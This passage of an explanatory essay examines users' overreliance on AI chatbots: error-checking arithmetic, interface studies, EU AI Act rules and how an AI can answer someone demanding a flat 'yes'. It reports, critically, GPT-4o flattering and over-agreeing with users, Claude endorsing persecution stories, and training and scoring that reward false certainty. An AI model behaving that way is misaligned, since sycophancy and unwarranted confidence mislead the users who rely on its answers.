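- The user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange also describes an "AI infallibility bias". Because an AI has a good record and its reasoning is hard to follow, users may assume that it has already considered their own reasons. The patient with the allergy might not mention it, assuming the chatbot would have asked if it mattered.

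Parts of Lange's argument fit current chatbots badly. Lange writes that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt, which would make their errors harder to spot than a human expert's. But Gemini 4 Argon fails to give a full answer to about half the questions on AA-Omniscience, and many chatbots hedge, though often in the wrong places. The condition about validated areas is also hard to apply to a chatbot that answers questions about everything. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the standard and says narrow medical imaging tools come close. The standard seems about right for a diagnosis but far too strict for a film's release date.

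Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems have no genuine expertise, and that highly accurate predictions do not oblige people to rely on an AI. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's biomedical ethics institute, they grant AI at most a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. These questions are hard partly because the usual concepts were made for people. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* explains that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack.

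Whether an AI counts as an expert matters much less to someone deciding whether to act on its answer than to someone asking whether anyone has a *duty* to believe it. A nurse can rely on a thermometer without thinking of it as an expert, as long as it is accurate and the nurse has some idea of when it isn't.

### When is a check worth making?

The rule given at the start was to check when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of an error, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the cost of the check. If the chance of an error is 3 percent and a check costs 1 unit, checking is worthwhile when the loss would be more than

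1 / 0.03 ≈ 33 units.

A two-minute check is worth making if an error would cause more than about an hour's trouble. Most questions about medication are well above that threshold, and most about recipes and film trivia are well below it.

The rule assumes that a check always catches the error. If it catches only a fraction *d* of errors, the left-hand side becomes *p* × *d* × *L*. A check that catches half of them is worth making only when the loss is above about 67 units. Asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" may catch few errors, and so may a web search on a subject where websites repeat the same mistake. When the stakes are high, a weak check is a reason to look for a better one, because the risk remains.

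A check is also pointless if its result would not change what the user does. Someone who will take an umbrella anyway, for example, does not need to verify the forecast. Many of the tests in Chu and Huang's scenarios had this problem.

However, the rule undervalues checking in the long run because it treats every answer separately. Lange warns, as do Ibrahim and colleagues, that professionals who always defer may lose the skills they need to notice errors. A radiologist who reads some scans unaided keeps *d* high for when it is needed. Users also need occasional checks on unimportant answers to estimate *p*, since without them they have no reliable value to use in the rule.

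### How does justified deference differ from belief in infallibility?

A user who defers to an AI for good reasons and a user who believes it is infallible behave the same way most of the time. Suppose both use an AI that is wrong 3 percent of the time, and checking an answer takes one minute. For 95 of the 100 questions each asks in a week, a wrong answer would waste less than 33 minutes, so checking would take more time on average than it saved. Both users accept those 95 answers unchecked, which is reasonable, and an observer who saw only those questions could not tell the two users apart.

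They act differently when the stakes rise or when something raises the chance of an error. For the calibrated user, the size of loss that justifies a check changes with the situation:

| Situation | Chance that the AI is wrong | Check if the loss is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 3% | 33 units |
| Unfamiliar subject, as hard for the AI as AA-Omniscience is for Fable 5.2 | 13% | 8 units |
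| The AI hedges, and it hedges six times as often on wrong answers as on right ones | 16% | 6 units |
| A reference book that is right 95 percent of the time gives the only other possible answer | 37% | 3 units |

For the believer, the chance of an error stays at zero in every row, so no loss is ever large enough.

A long enough record of correct answers can justify very high trust in an AI, and with it a habit of almost never checking, but no record can justify certainty. An AI that is wrong 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly (0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times), so a user who has checked 100 answers and found no mistakes can't comfortably rule out a 3 percent error rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 checked answers, all correct. The record also applies only to the model that was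 checked and the kinds of question it was asked.

The Avianca case shows how little doubt it takes to make a check worthwhile. The lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine. If looking up a cited case in a legal database takes a lawyer five minutes at $300 an hour, the check costs $25. It would have been worth making if there was more than a 0.5 percent chance that the cited case was fake and would lead to the fine, even ignoring the damage to the lawyers' reputations and to their client. A lawyer who thought ChatGPT was right 99 percent of the time would still have had good reason to check.

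Schwartz also had contrary evidence, since nobody could find the cases. Published decisions are usually easy to find, so a calibrated user would treat a failed search as strong evidence that a case doesn't exist. Schwartz, by his own account, explained the failed searches away.

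## Which product designs and working rules improve calibration?

Links to real sources are among the best-supported ways to help chatbot users tell right answers from wrong ones, though most users never open the links. Several other tested measures mainly make people follow the AI less often, whether or not it is right.

A better test of a measure than a fall in overreliance is the gap between the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. This gap widens when people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A general loss of trust also reduces overreliance, but it lowers both shares without widening the gap. A warning that made people reject half of all answers at random would have this effect.

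### Links to sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A chatbot answered every question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to websites, both or neither.

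| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | +3 |

The first gap is negative because the team chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Links changed the gap by 16 points. The rise for right answers could be due to chance, but links clearly affected right and wrong answers differently (*p* = 0.002).

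But links alone are not always the best choice. If people accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, they would get 69 percent of the questions right with links alone and 74 percent with links and an explanation. Someone who accepted every answer would get 90 percent. With an AI that good, on questions this hard, rejecting right answers lowers people's accuracy far more than accepting wrong ones.

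Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, so the links could not have helped them. Another 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split between people who always check and people who never do. If the people who skip the links are mostly those who trust the AI most, links are least useful to the users who most need to check its answers.

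When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still accepted its answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for those who had links but ignored them. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. All the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages, but Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is.

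Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions appeared on only three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

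Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions, which would save users the trouble of looking for them. Highlighting could help users tell right answers from wrong ones if contradictions are more common in wrong answers, as they were in their study, where none of the 12 explanations for right answers had one. But they did not test highlighting, and people accepted most of the self-contradictory answers, so some users might ignore the highlighted words too.

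### Friendly conversation and a button for checking

In *Chat but Verify* (*Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026), Liao and Sundar tested how a chatbot's style affects trust in false information. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a health assistant. Each participant sent it one question and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

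People trusted the chatbot more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions, which is less likely to come to mind when a reply is chatty. On this account, people trust the chatbot more because it seems less like a machine, not because they believe machines are objective.

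The experiment also varied whether people were warned about errors and could check the information. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a second could click a button to check it, a third had to click the button to continue, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the icon alone was not enough and that trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so.

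Some of that fall may have occurred because people who already had doubts were more likely to click. Requiring everyone to click avoids this problem and also reaches the most trusting users, although people can click without reading what appears. The experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell true answers from false ones, because every answer was false and anything that made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement.

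A conversation that makes a chatbot's answers more useful can also make users less wary of them. Many chatbots now ask about a user's preferences before they answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the AI first asked two questions, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person received three responses, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

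People who had answered the AI's questions spent less time reviewing its responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a mistake if it concerned something the AI had asked about. For example, if a response respected their wish to install the lock themselves, they could more easily overlook that it missed the deadline.

The questions did not change people's general trust in the AI, so a company that relied on a trust questionnaire would have missed the problem. Asking people about their habits might not have revealed it either, because 143 of the 180 had said they always or often compare options and check details when using AI.

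### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make users think about a decision before they can go on. The AI might hold back its advice until the user has answered, or ask the user to explain why the advice could be wrong. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation. Doctors, for example, may have to consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

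Answering before seeing the AI's answer helps users calibrate their trust because they can then see whether the AI agrees with them. In the earlier example of a user and a more accurate AI, an AI error was twice as likely after a disagreement. A user who believes the AI is infallible also sees the disagreement but doesn't treat it as a sign that the AI may be wrong.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), a study of an AI that recommended decisions, found that forcing functions, which prompt users to think before accepting a recommendation, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. The benefit went mainly to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

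Later results are mixed. According to the literature review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They were least effective for people with a low need for cognition, meaning those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This trait is distinct from high trust in AI, but forcing functions seem especially unlikely to help people who have both, since they neither enjoy checking nor see a reason for it.

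In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a forcing function and two other measures on advice from an LLM. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which the researchers had arranged to be good or bad, and could change their answers.

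The forcing function was to imply the answer instead of stating it. On the logic questions, the AI argued for an option without naming it, and on the jars it left out the last step of the calculation. Other participants saw a disclaimer after the advice, or coloured highlighting on words where the model was less certain. The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

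| Form of the advice | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The implied answer protected people from bad advice on the logic questions, but on the jars it made them less likely to follow both good and bad advice, apparently because some didn't think the AI's number was worth working out. If any move towards that number counts as following it, the implied answer cut the rate of following from 91 to 67 percent for helpful advice and from 85 to 57 percent for unhelpful advice.

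Everyone in this experiment answered first, so the results cannot show whether answering first helps. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may itself work as a forcing function.

Forcing functions may also work on longer pieces of writing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

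The assumptions question led to the lowest overreliance and the what-if question to the highest. The difference between them was significant, but neither differed significantly from having no question. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". Users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which question worked.

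A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It ranks the four groups for accuracy in exactly the reverse order, with the assumptions group last instead of first. It also reverses the finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. The analysis may have mistakenly modelled the odds of an inaccurate verdict instead of an accurate one. If so, people asked the assumptions question had about half the odds of an inaccurate verdict compared with people asked no question (odds ratio 0.45, *p* = 0.002). The team would need to check this before anyone relied on either reading.

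### General disclaimers

A disclaimer is the easiest measure to add and one of the most common. Because the same disclaimer appears on every answer, users can't use it to tell which answers are wrong. A user who already knows how often the AI is wrong therefore has no reason to change their estimate when they see it. The disclaimer can help only if users learn something new from it or if it reminds them to check.

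Surprisingly, a disclaimer was the only measure in Bo and colleagues' study that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. It reminded people to verify the information because the AI might not know their full situation. However, the improvement appeared only on the logic questions and was barely significant (*p* = 0.04). The team made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result this strong could easily be luck. People who saw the disclaimer also spent little extra time on the advice, which makes it less likely that they checked it much more carefully.

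The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the study as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. The disclaimer's results look more like the opposite. It did not significantly change how accurate people thought the advice was, but people followed less of the bad advice on the logic questions.

Even if the effect is real, it may not last. Each participant saw the disclaimer four times, whereas a regular chatbot user might see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues point to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. A user who believes the AI is infallible can also dismiss a permanent disclaimer as legal boilerplate. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only where errors are common, which would give users some information about which answers to doubt, but they did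 not test this.

### Warnings triggered by behaviour

Liu and colleagues suggested instead showing a warning when a user seems to be relying on the AI without checking, for example by pasting whole paragraphs unedited. They did not build or test such a system.

Warning users when they accept answers unchecked could reach the most trusting users better than the other approaches, because it targets people who never check. But a user's failure to check doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong. Suppose an AI is correct 97 percent of the time and a user accepts everything unchecked. If every unchecked answer set off a warning, 97 of every 100 warnings would be for correct answers, and the user would soon learn to dismiss them.

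Warnings would be more selective if they were based on both the user's behaviour and the AI's own uncertainty. But if the AI is uncertain six times as often on wrong answers as on right ones, only about 16 of every 100 warnings would concern an error. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related approach, in which the AI explains alternative answers when its confidence is low and only its preferred answer when its confidence is high.

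### Reliance drills

Employers can also plant mistakes in an AI's output to test whether staff catch them, much as companies send fake phishing emails to their own employees. In such a reliance drill, a hospital might put a few errors into AI-written patient summaries, see which ones doctors notice, and correct the rest before anyone acts on them.

A very accurate AI makes too few mistakes to show who would catch them, so a drill plants errors in its summaries. The drill should also count how often people reject correct summaries, because otherwise a doctor who flagged every summary would get a perfect score.

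The results would be more precise for a department than for one doctor. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 21 points. For ten similar doctors tested on a total of 200 planted errors, the margin would be about 7 points.

The type of error also affects how many people catch it. Before their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people one AI response that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its own source. Six people caught the first error and one caught the second. A hospital that planted only the easier type would overestimate how well its staff catch AI errors.

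Experiments regularly use planted errors to measure overreliance, but that doesn't show that repeated drills that plant errors reduce it at work. There is some reason to hope they do, because people in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed a bad adviser less when they learned after each conversation that it had been wrong. Staff who expect drills also have more reason to check. If an AI is wrong once in 100 answers and the employer plants one more error per 100, any given answer is about twice as likely to contain an error.

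An employee who believes the AI is infallible can easily object, though, that the employer made the planted error, so it isn't evidence of how often the AI is wrong. A drill can show this person that they don't check the AI's work, but to challenge the belief itself, the employer would also have to show them mistakes the AI made on its own.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require some attention to overreliance on "high-risk" systems, such as those banks use to decide whether someone is creditworthy. These rules normally don't apply when someone asks a general chatbot about a film or a court case.

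According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it are able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the EU AI Act calls automation bias. These people must also be able to understand the system's limitations and to disregard or override its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

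The duty is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to support their staff in developing that knowledge.

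Article 14 requires that people be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no standard for how many errors they must catch. Awareness may not be enough, since people in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator who knew that the automatic routine was fallible still missed many of its failures. A provider could plant errors to test whether its design works in practice, but the article doesn't explicitly require this.

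The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Two people who each independently catch half of the false matches will together catch three-quarters of them, but they will catch none if both assume that the system is right.

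## How should an AI answer a user who will not accept that it may be wrong?

An AI can give such a user a short, direct answer that includes the condition most likely to change it, such as "yes, if you use the room only for work". This can help even someone who thinks the AI is never wrong, because they can check their own situation without having to doubt the AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to be honest about uncertainty, but the ratings and tests that developers use can reward false certainty.

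### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Two of the values matter most here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

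Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage of the Spec about two opposite mistakes. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in cases they did not foresee, while one that "privately decides" what they really want risks paternalism. OpenAI says the model should point out what the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to them.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is Anthropic's long description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. It says that Claude should "basically never" lie or actively deceive anyone, and it rules out even the white lies that many people think are harmless. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by Mowshowitz, lists "calibrated" among the parts of honesty that Anthropic asks for, meaning that Claude should sound as sure as it has reason to be.

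Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid needless caveats, vague answers and condescension about what people can handle. It holds that unhelpful answers have real downsides and are never automatically safe. Askell and Carlsmith accept the kinds of reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

### Where the two documents differ

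The Spec consists mainly of principles and rules for action, while the constitution puts more weight on character and judgement. Mowshowitz thinks the latest revision may have widened this contrast.

In the previous version of its Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to include a concise disclaimer or suggest professional help when they answered sensitive medical, legal or financial questions. Companies that built products on the models could change this rule, but their users could not. Anthropic is wary of such rules. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs.

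Anthropic and OpenAI also treat a user's likely second thoughts slightly differently. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude has to judge which kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. OpenAI lets its models consider the same question, but they may not treat a prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. The difference may be small in practice, since Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

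Neither document settles what to do when a user forbids hedges. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The new Spec drops most rules about style, and the model should adapt its style to what people prefer. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Whether a user can switch off a hedge therefore depends on whether the hedge is a matter of style or part of the answer.

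A model may not follow its developer's document. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users and agreed with them too much after an April 2025 update, although OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited this. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the Spec.

### Why training can reward false certainty

Developers usually train a chatbot first on a very large amount of text and then on feedback about its answers. A common method is to train a second program, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer answers that sound certain, the chatbot can learn to sound certain whether or not it has good reason to.

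Sharma and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in Claude users' ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. In some such conversations, the AI endorsed users' elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED".

The higher ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential do not show that users like being misled. These conversations were more often about subjects such as relationships and health, which people may rate more generously than technical help, where a mistake is easy to see. Disempowerment also includes much besides false certainty, such as having the AI write every message to a romantic partner.

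A more general problem with ratings is that users often give them before finding out whether the answer was right. A freelancer who asks a tax question will probably rate the answer within a minute or two, if at all, but may not learn that it was wrong until the tax authority writes a year later. A confident wrong answer can therefore get the same thumbs-up as a confident right one.

A preference model could in principle correct for this by favouring answers that serve people better in the long run. Sharma and colleagues tested one that its developers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Developers therefore can't count on this kind of training to remove the problem, though the result doesn't show that the model favours such replies overall.

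Accuracy tests can also encourage models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it doesn't know.

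Kalai and colleagues suggest taking points away for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If *p* is the chance of being right and a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering pays when

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a test gives one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. AA-Omniscience calculates its net score this way, so even a test that penalizes errors can reward an answer that is barely more likely to be right than wrong. Subtracting nine points for a wrong answer raises the threshold to 90 percent, which is closer to what most people would want from advice on drug doses.

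### Models can hedge better when asked

A model may have useful information about its own uncertainty but leave it out unless someone asks. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* tested this by giving several models factual questions with and without an instruction to hedge if unsure. A small program trained on people's ratings then converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score.

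The table shows discrimination for three of the models on two sets of questions. Steyvers and colleagues used the same measure, in which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A refusal to answer counts as zero confidence.

| Model | SimpleQA, question only | SimpleQA, told to hedge | PopQA, question only | PopQA, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
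| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The instruction improved discrimination for all three models on both sets and on a third, by about 0.09 on average. Calibration also improved every time, though it often remained poor. On SimpleQA, where GPT-5 mini answers only about 20 percent of the questions correctly, its calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.34. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less prompting.

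The researchers did not test users who demand certainty. But if telling a model to hedge makes its wording more informative, telling it not to hedge will probably make the wording less informative. This is true by definition when a model may reply only "yes" or "no", because an answer that is 95 percent likely to be right then looks the same as one that is 55 percent likely. A reader who knows nothing about the subject would have a discrimination score of 0.5.

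Numbers might suit an impatient user better than hedges. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than its hedges did, with discrimination of 0.79 compared with 0.67. "Yes, 80 percent sure" also takes no longer to read than "I think so, but I'm not certain". However, the scores were less well calibrated than the hedges on that set, so a user could learn to check the low-scoring answers first but should not take "80 percent" literally.

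### A question about a spare room

Suppose a freelance designer in the United States writes to a chatbot: "I rent my flat and work from the spare room. Can I deduct part of the rent? You're never wrong, just tell me yes or no."

Under US federal tax rules, freelancers can generally deduct the cost of a room they use regularly and only for their business, if it is their main place of work. A spare room that doubles as a guest bedroom doesn't normally qualify. The designer hasn't told the chatbot whether guests sleep there.

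Here are three possible replies:

- **False certainty.** "Yes."
- **Blanket disclaimer.** "Yes, but I'm an AI and can make mistakes. Please consult a tax professional."
- **Answer with a condition.** "Yes, if you use the room only for work. If guests sleep there, no. The tax authority's Publication 587 explains the rule."

To compare them, we can imagine 100 freelancers sending the same message. "Yes" is right for the 80 who use the room only as an office and wrong for the 20 who have a guest bed in it. The numbers are invented.

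After the first reply, everyone claims the deduction. After the second, suppose a quarter of the freelancers get nervous and don't claim it, whether or not they have a guest bed. After the third, suppose 15 of the 20 with a guest bed realise they don't qualify, and 4 of the 80 without one misread the rule and don't claim the deduction.

| Reply | Acted on "yes" when it was right | Acted on "yes" when it was wrong | Gap (points) | Correct decisions |
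|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80 |
| Blanket disclaimer | 75% | 75% | 0 | 65 |
| Answer with a condition | 95% | 25% | 70 | 91 |

The blanket disclaimer reduces overreliance by a quarter but doesn't help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because people with and without a guest bed get the same warning. It leads to fewer correct decisions than a flat "yes" does. This comparison may slightly understate the disclaimer's benefit, since some of the nervous freelancers might pay a professional and get the right answer. Bo and colleagues also found weak evidence that a disclaimer helped on logic questions.

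The third reply works better because it states the rule with a condition, and each freelancer already knows whether there is a bed in the room, so they can tell whether the rule applies to them. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, a precise description of a piece similarly helped people reject wrong moves, even though the AI sounded just as confident.

These numbers depend on people reading past the first word. Many participants in the experiments described earlier accepted self-contradictory answers, so some freelancers would surely stop reading at "yes". If only 5 of the 20 noticed the condition, the gap would shrink to 20 points. Putting the condition first might help, as in "If you use the room only for work, yes."

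The older version of the Spec has a close parallel, in which a user asks why they get dizzy when they stand up. OpenAI marks the flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. In the acceptable reply, the model names that condition as the typical cause, lists what can lead to it and explains when to see a doctor. In a nearby example about buying shares, OpenAI also marks a reply that offers little beyond a disclaimer as a violation.

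### Can a condition reach someone who thinks the AI is infallible?

A user who gives no weight to the possibility that an AI is wrong will ignore a hedge, but may still act on a condition stated in the answer. For example, a freelancer who believes everything a chatbot writes will also believe that a room must be used only for work to qualify for the home office deduction. If the room has a guest bed in it, they will correctly decide not to claim the deduction.

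A user who thinks the AI can't be wrong also has every reason to follow its instructions, such as "look up this year's limit before you file", though they may think it a waste of time. Such instructions matter when the AI's own knowledge is in doubt, for example because the law may have changed since its training. Facts about the spare room can't settle that doubt, so the AI has to say which fact may be out of date and where to find the current one.

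The right response to "you're never wrong" is less clear. Many people who write this are only being friendly or impatient, so a lecture would be strange. But if the AI says nothing, a user who means it may take the silence as agreement. A correction such as "I do get tax questions wrong" would be honest and quick to read.

A user who sincerely believes that the AI is never wrong should also believe it when it says that it sometimes gets tax questions wrong. These beliefs contradict each other, and the easiest way to resolve the contradiction is to treat the AI's statement as modesty. A real example would be harder to explain away. If the AI gave the wrong filing date earlier in the conversation, it could point to that mistake and link to the correct date. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed an adviser less after learning that it had been wrong, which gives some reason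 to expect this to help. A user could still decide that filing dates are a special case.

### Is it paternalistic to say more than "yes"?

An adult who asks for a yes or no may know that tax rules have conditions but have decided that the sum is small and that they would rather take a risk than read about them. On this view, an AI that adds a condition overrules a choice that belongs to the user. Sharma and colleagues themselves suggest that the high ratings for disempowering conversations could reflect a robust human desire to defer. If people do want to defer, it is not obvious that an AI should try to talk them out of it.

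OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also cites respect for autonomy as a reason for models to follow people's instructions instead of deciding for themselves what is good for society.

The objection is valid for some replies. It would be paternalistic to refuse to answer until the user admits that AI makes mistakes, or to repeat a warning the user has already acknowledged. A user can also reasonably ask an AI to drop stock reminders that it can be wrong, since they have heard them before and the reminders don't change the answer.

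The condition about the room is different because it is part of the answer. Without it, the chatbot has no basis for telling this designer "yes". The designer can defer to the chatbot on what the law says, but not on whether there is a bed in the spare room. The condition also leaves the decision with the designer, who may still claim the deduction and take the risk. If they reply that the room is only an office, the chatbot can say "yes" without adding anything.

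A question is harder to answer when it has no condition that the user can check, perhaps because courts disagree about the rule. The honest short answer is then "probably", even if the user insists on "yes". The AI isn't withholding anything the user has a right to, though someone could call this paternalistic too, because it doesn't have a justified "yes" to give.

### Ignored caveats and lost customers

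If users ignore caveats that appear on every answer, an AI should use fewer and make each one specific. It could mention a doubt only when it might change what the user does. The condition about the room passes this test, but a warning that tax law is complicated does not. Anthropic asks for something similar when it tells Claude to leave out caveats that "aren't necessary or useful".

But even specific conditions can become tiresome. Most answers depend on something, and an AI that listed every condition would teach its users to skip them. If a question has five possible exceptions, it makes sense to name the one or two most likely to apply and link to the rest, though the answer will sometimes leave out the exception that mattered.

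The commercial objection is that users may move to a chatbot that gives them the "yes" they want. If they do, the company loses customers, but users as a group need not be worse off. In the spare-room example, the answer with a condition leads to 5 wrong claims per 100 freelancers, and the flat "yes" leads to 20. If a share *s* of them move to a rival that says "yes" to everyone, the number of wrong claims per 100 is

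5 × (1 − *s*) + 20 × *s* = 5 + 15*s*,

which is below 20 unless everybody leaves. Honesty could backfire if the rival was also less accurate. If its users made 40 wrong claims per 100, the total would exceed 20 once more than about 43 percent of the freelancers had left.

Askell and Carlsmith argue that honesty is beneficial over time because Claude talks to so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", in which a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in later ones. This argument is most convincing where users discover mistakes quickly. With tax advice, users may never discover that a "yes" was wrong, so a company whose chatbot gives false certainty could keep its customers' trust for years.
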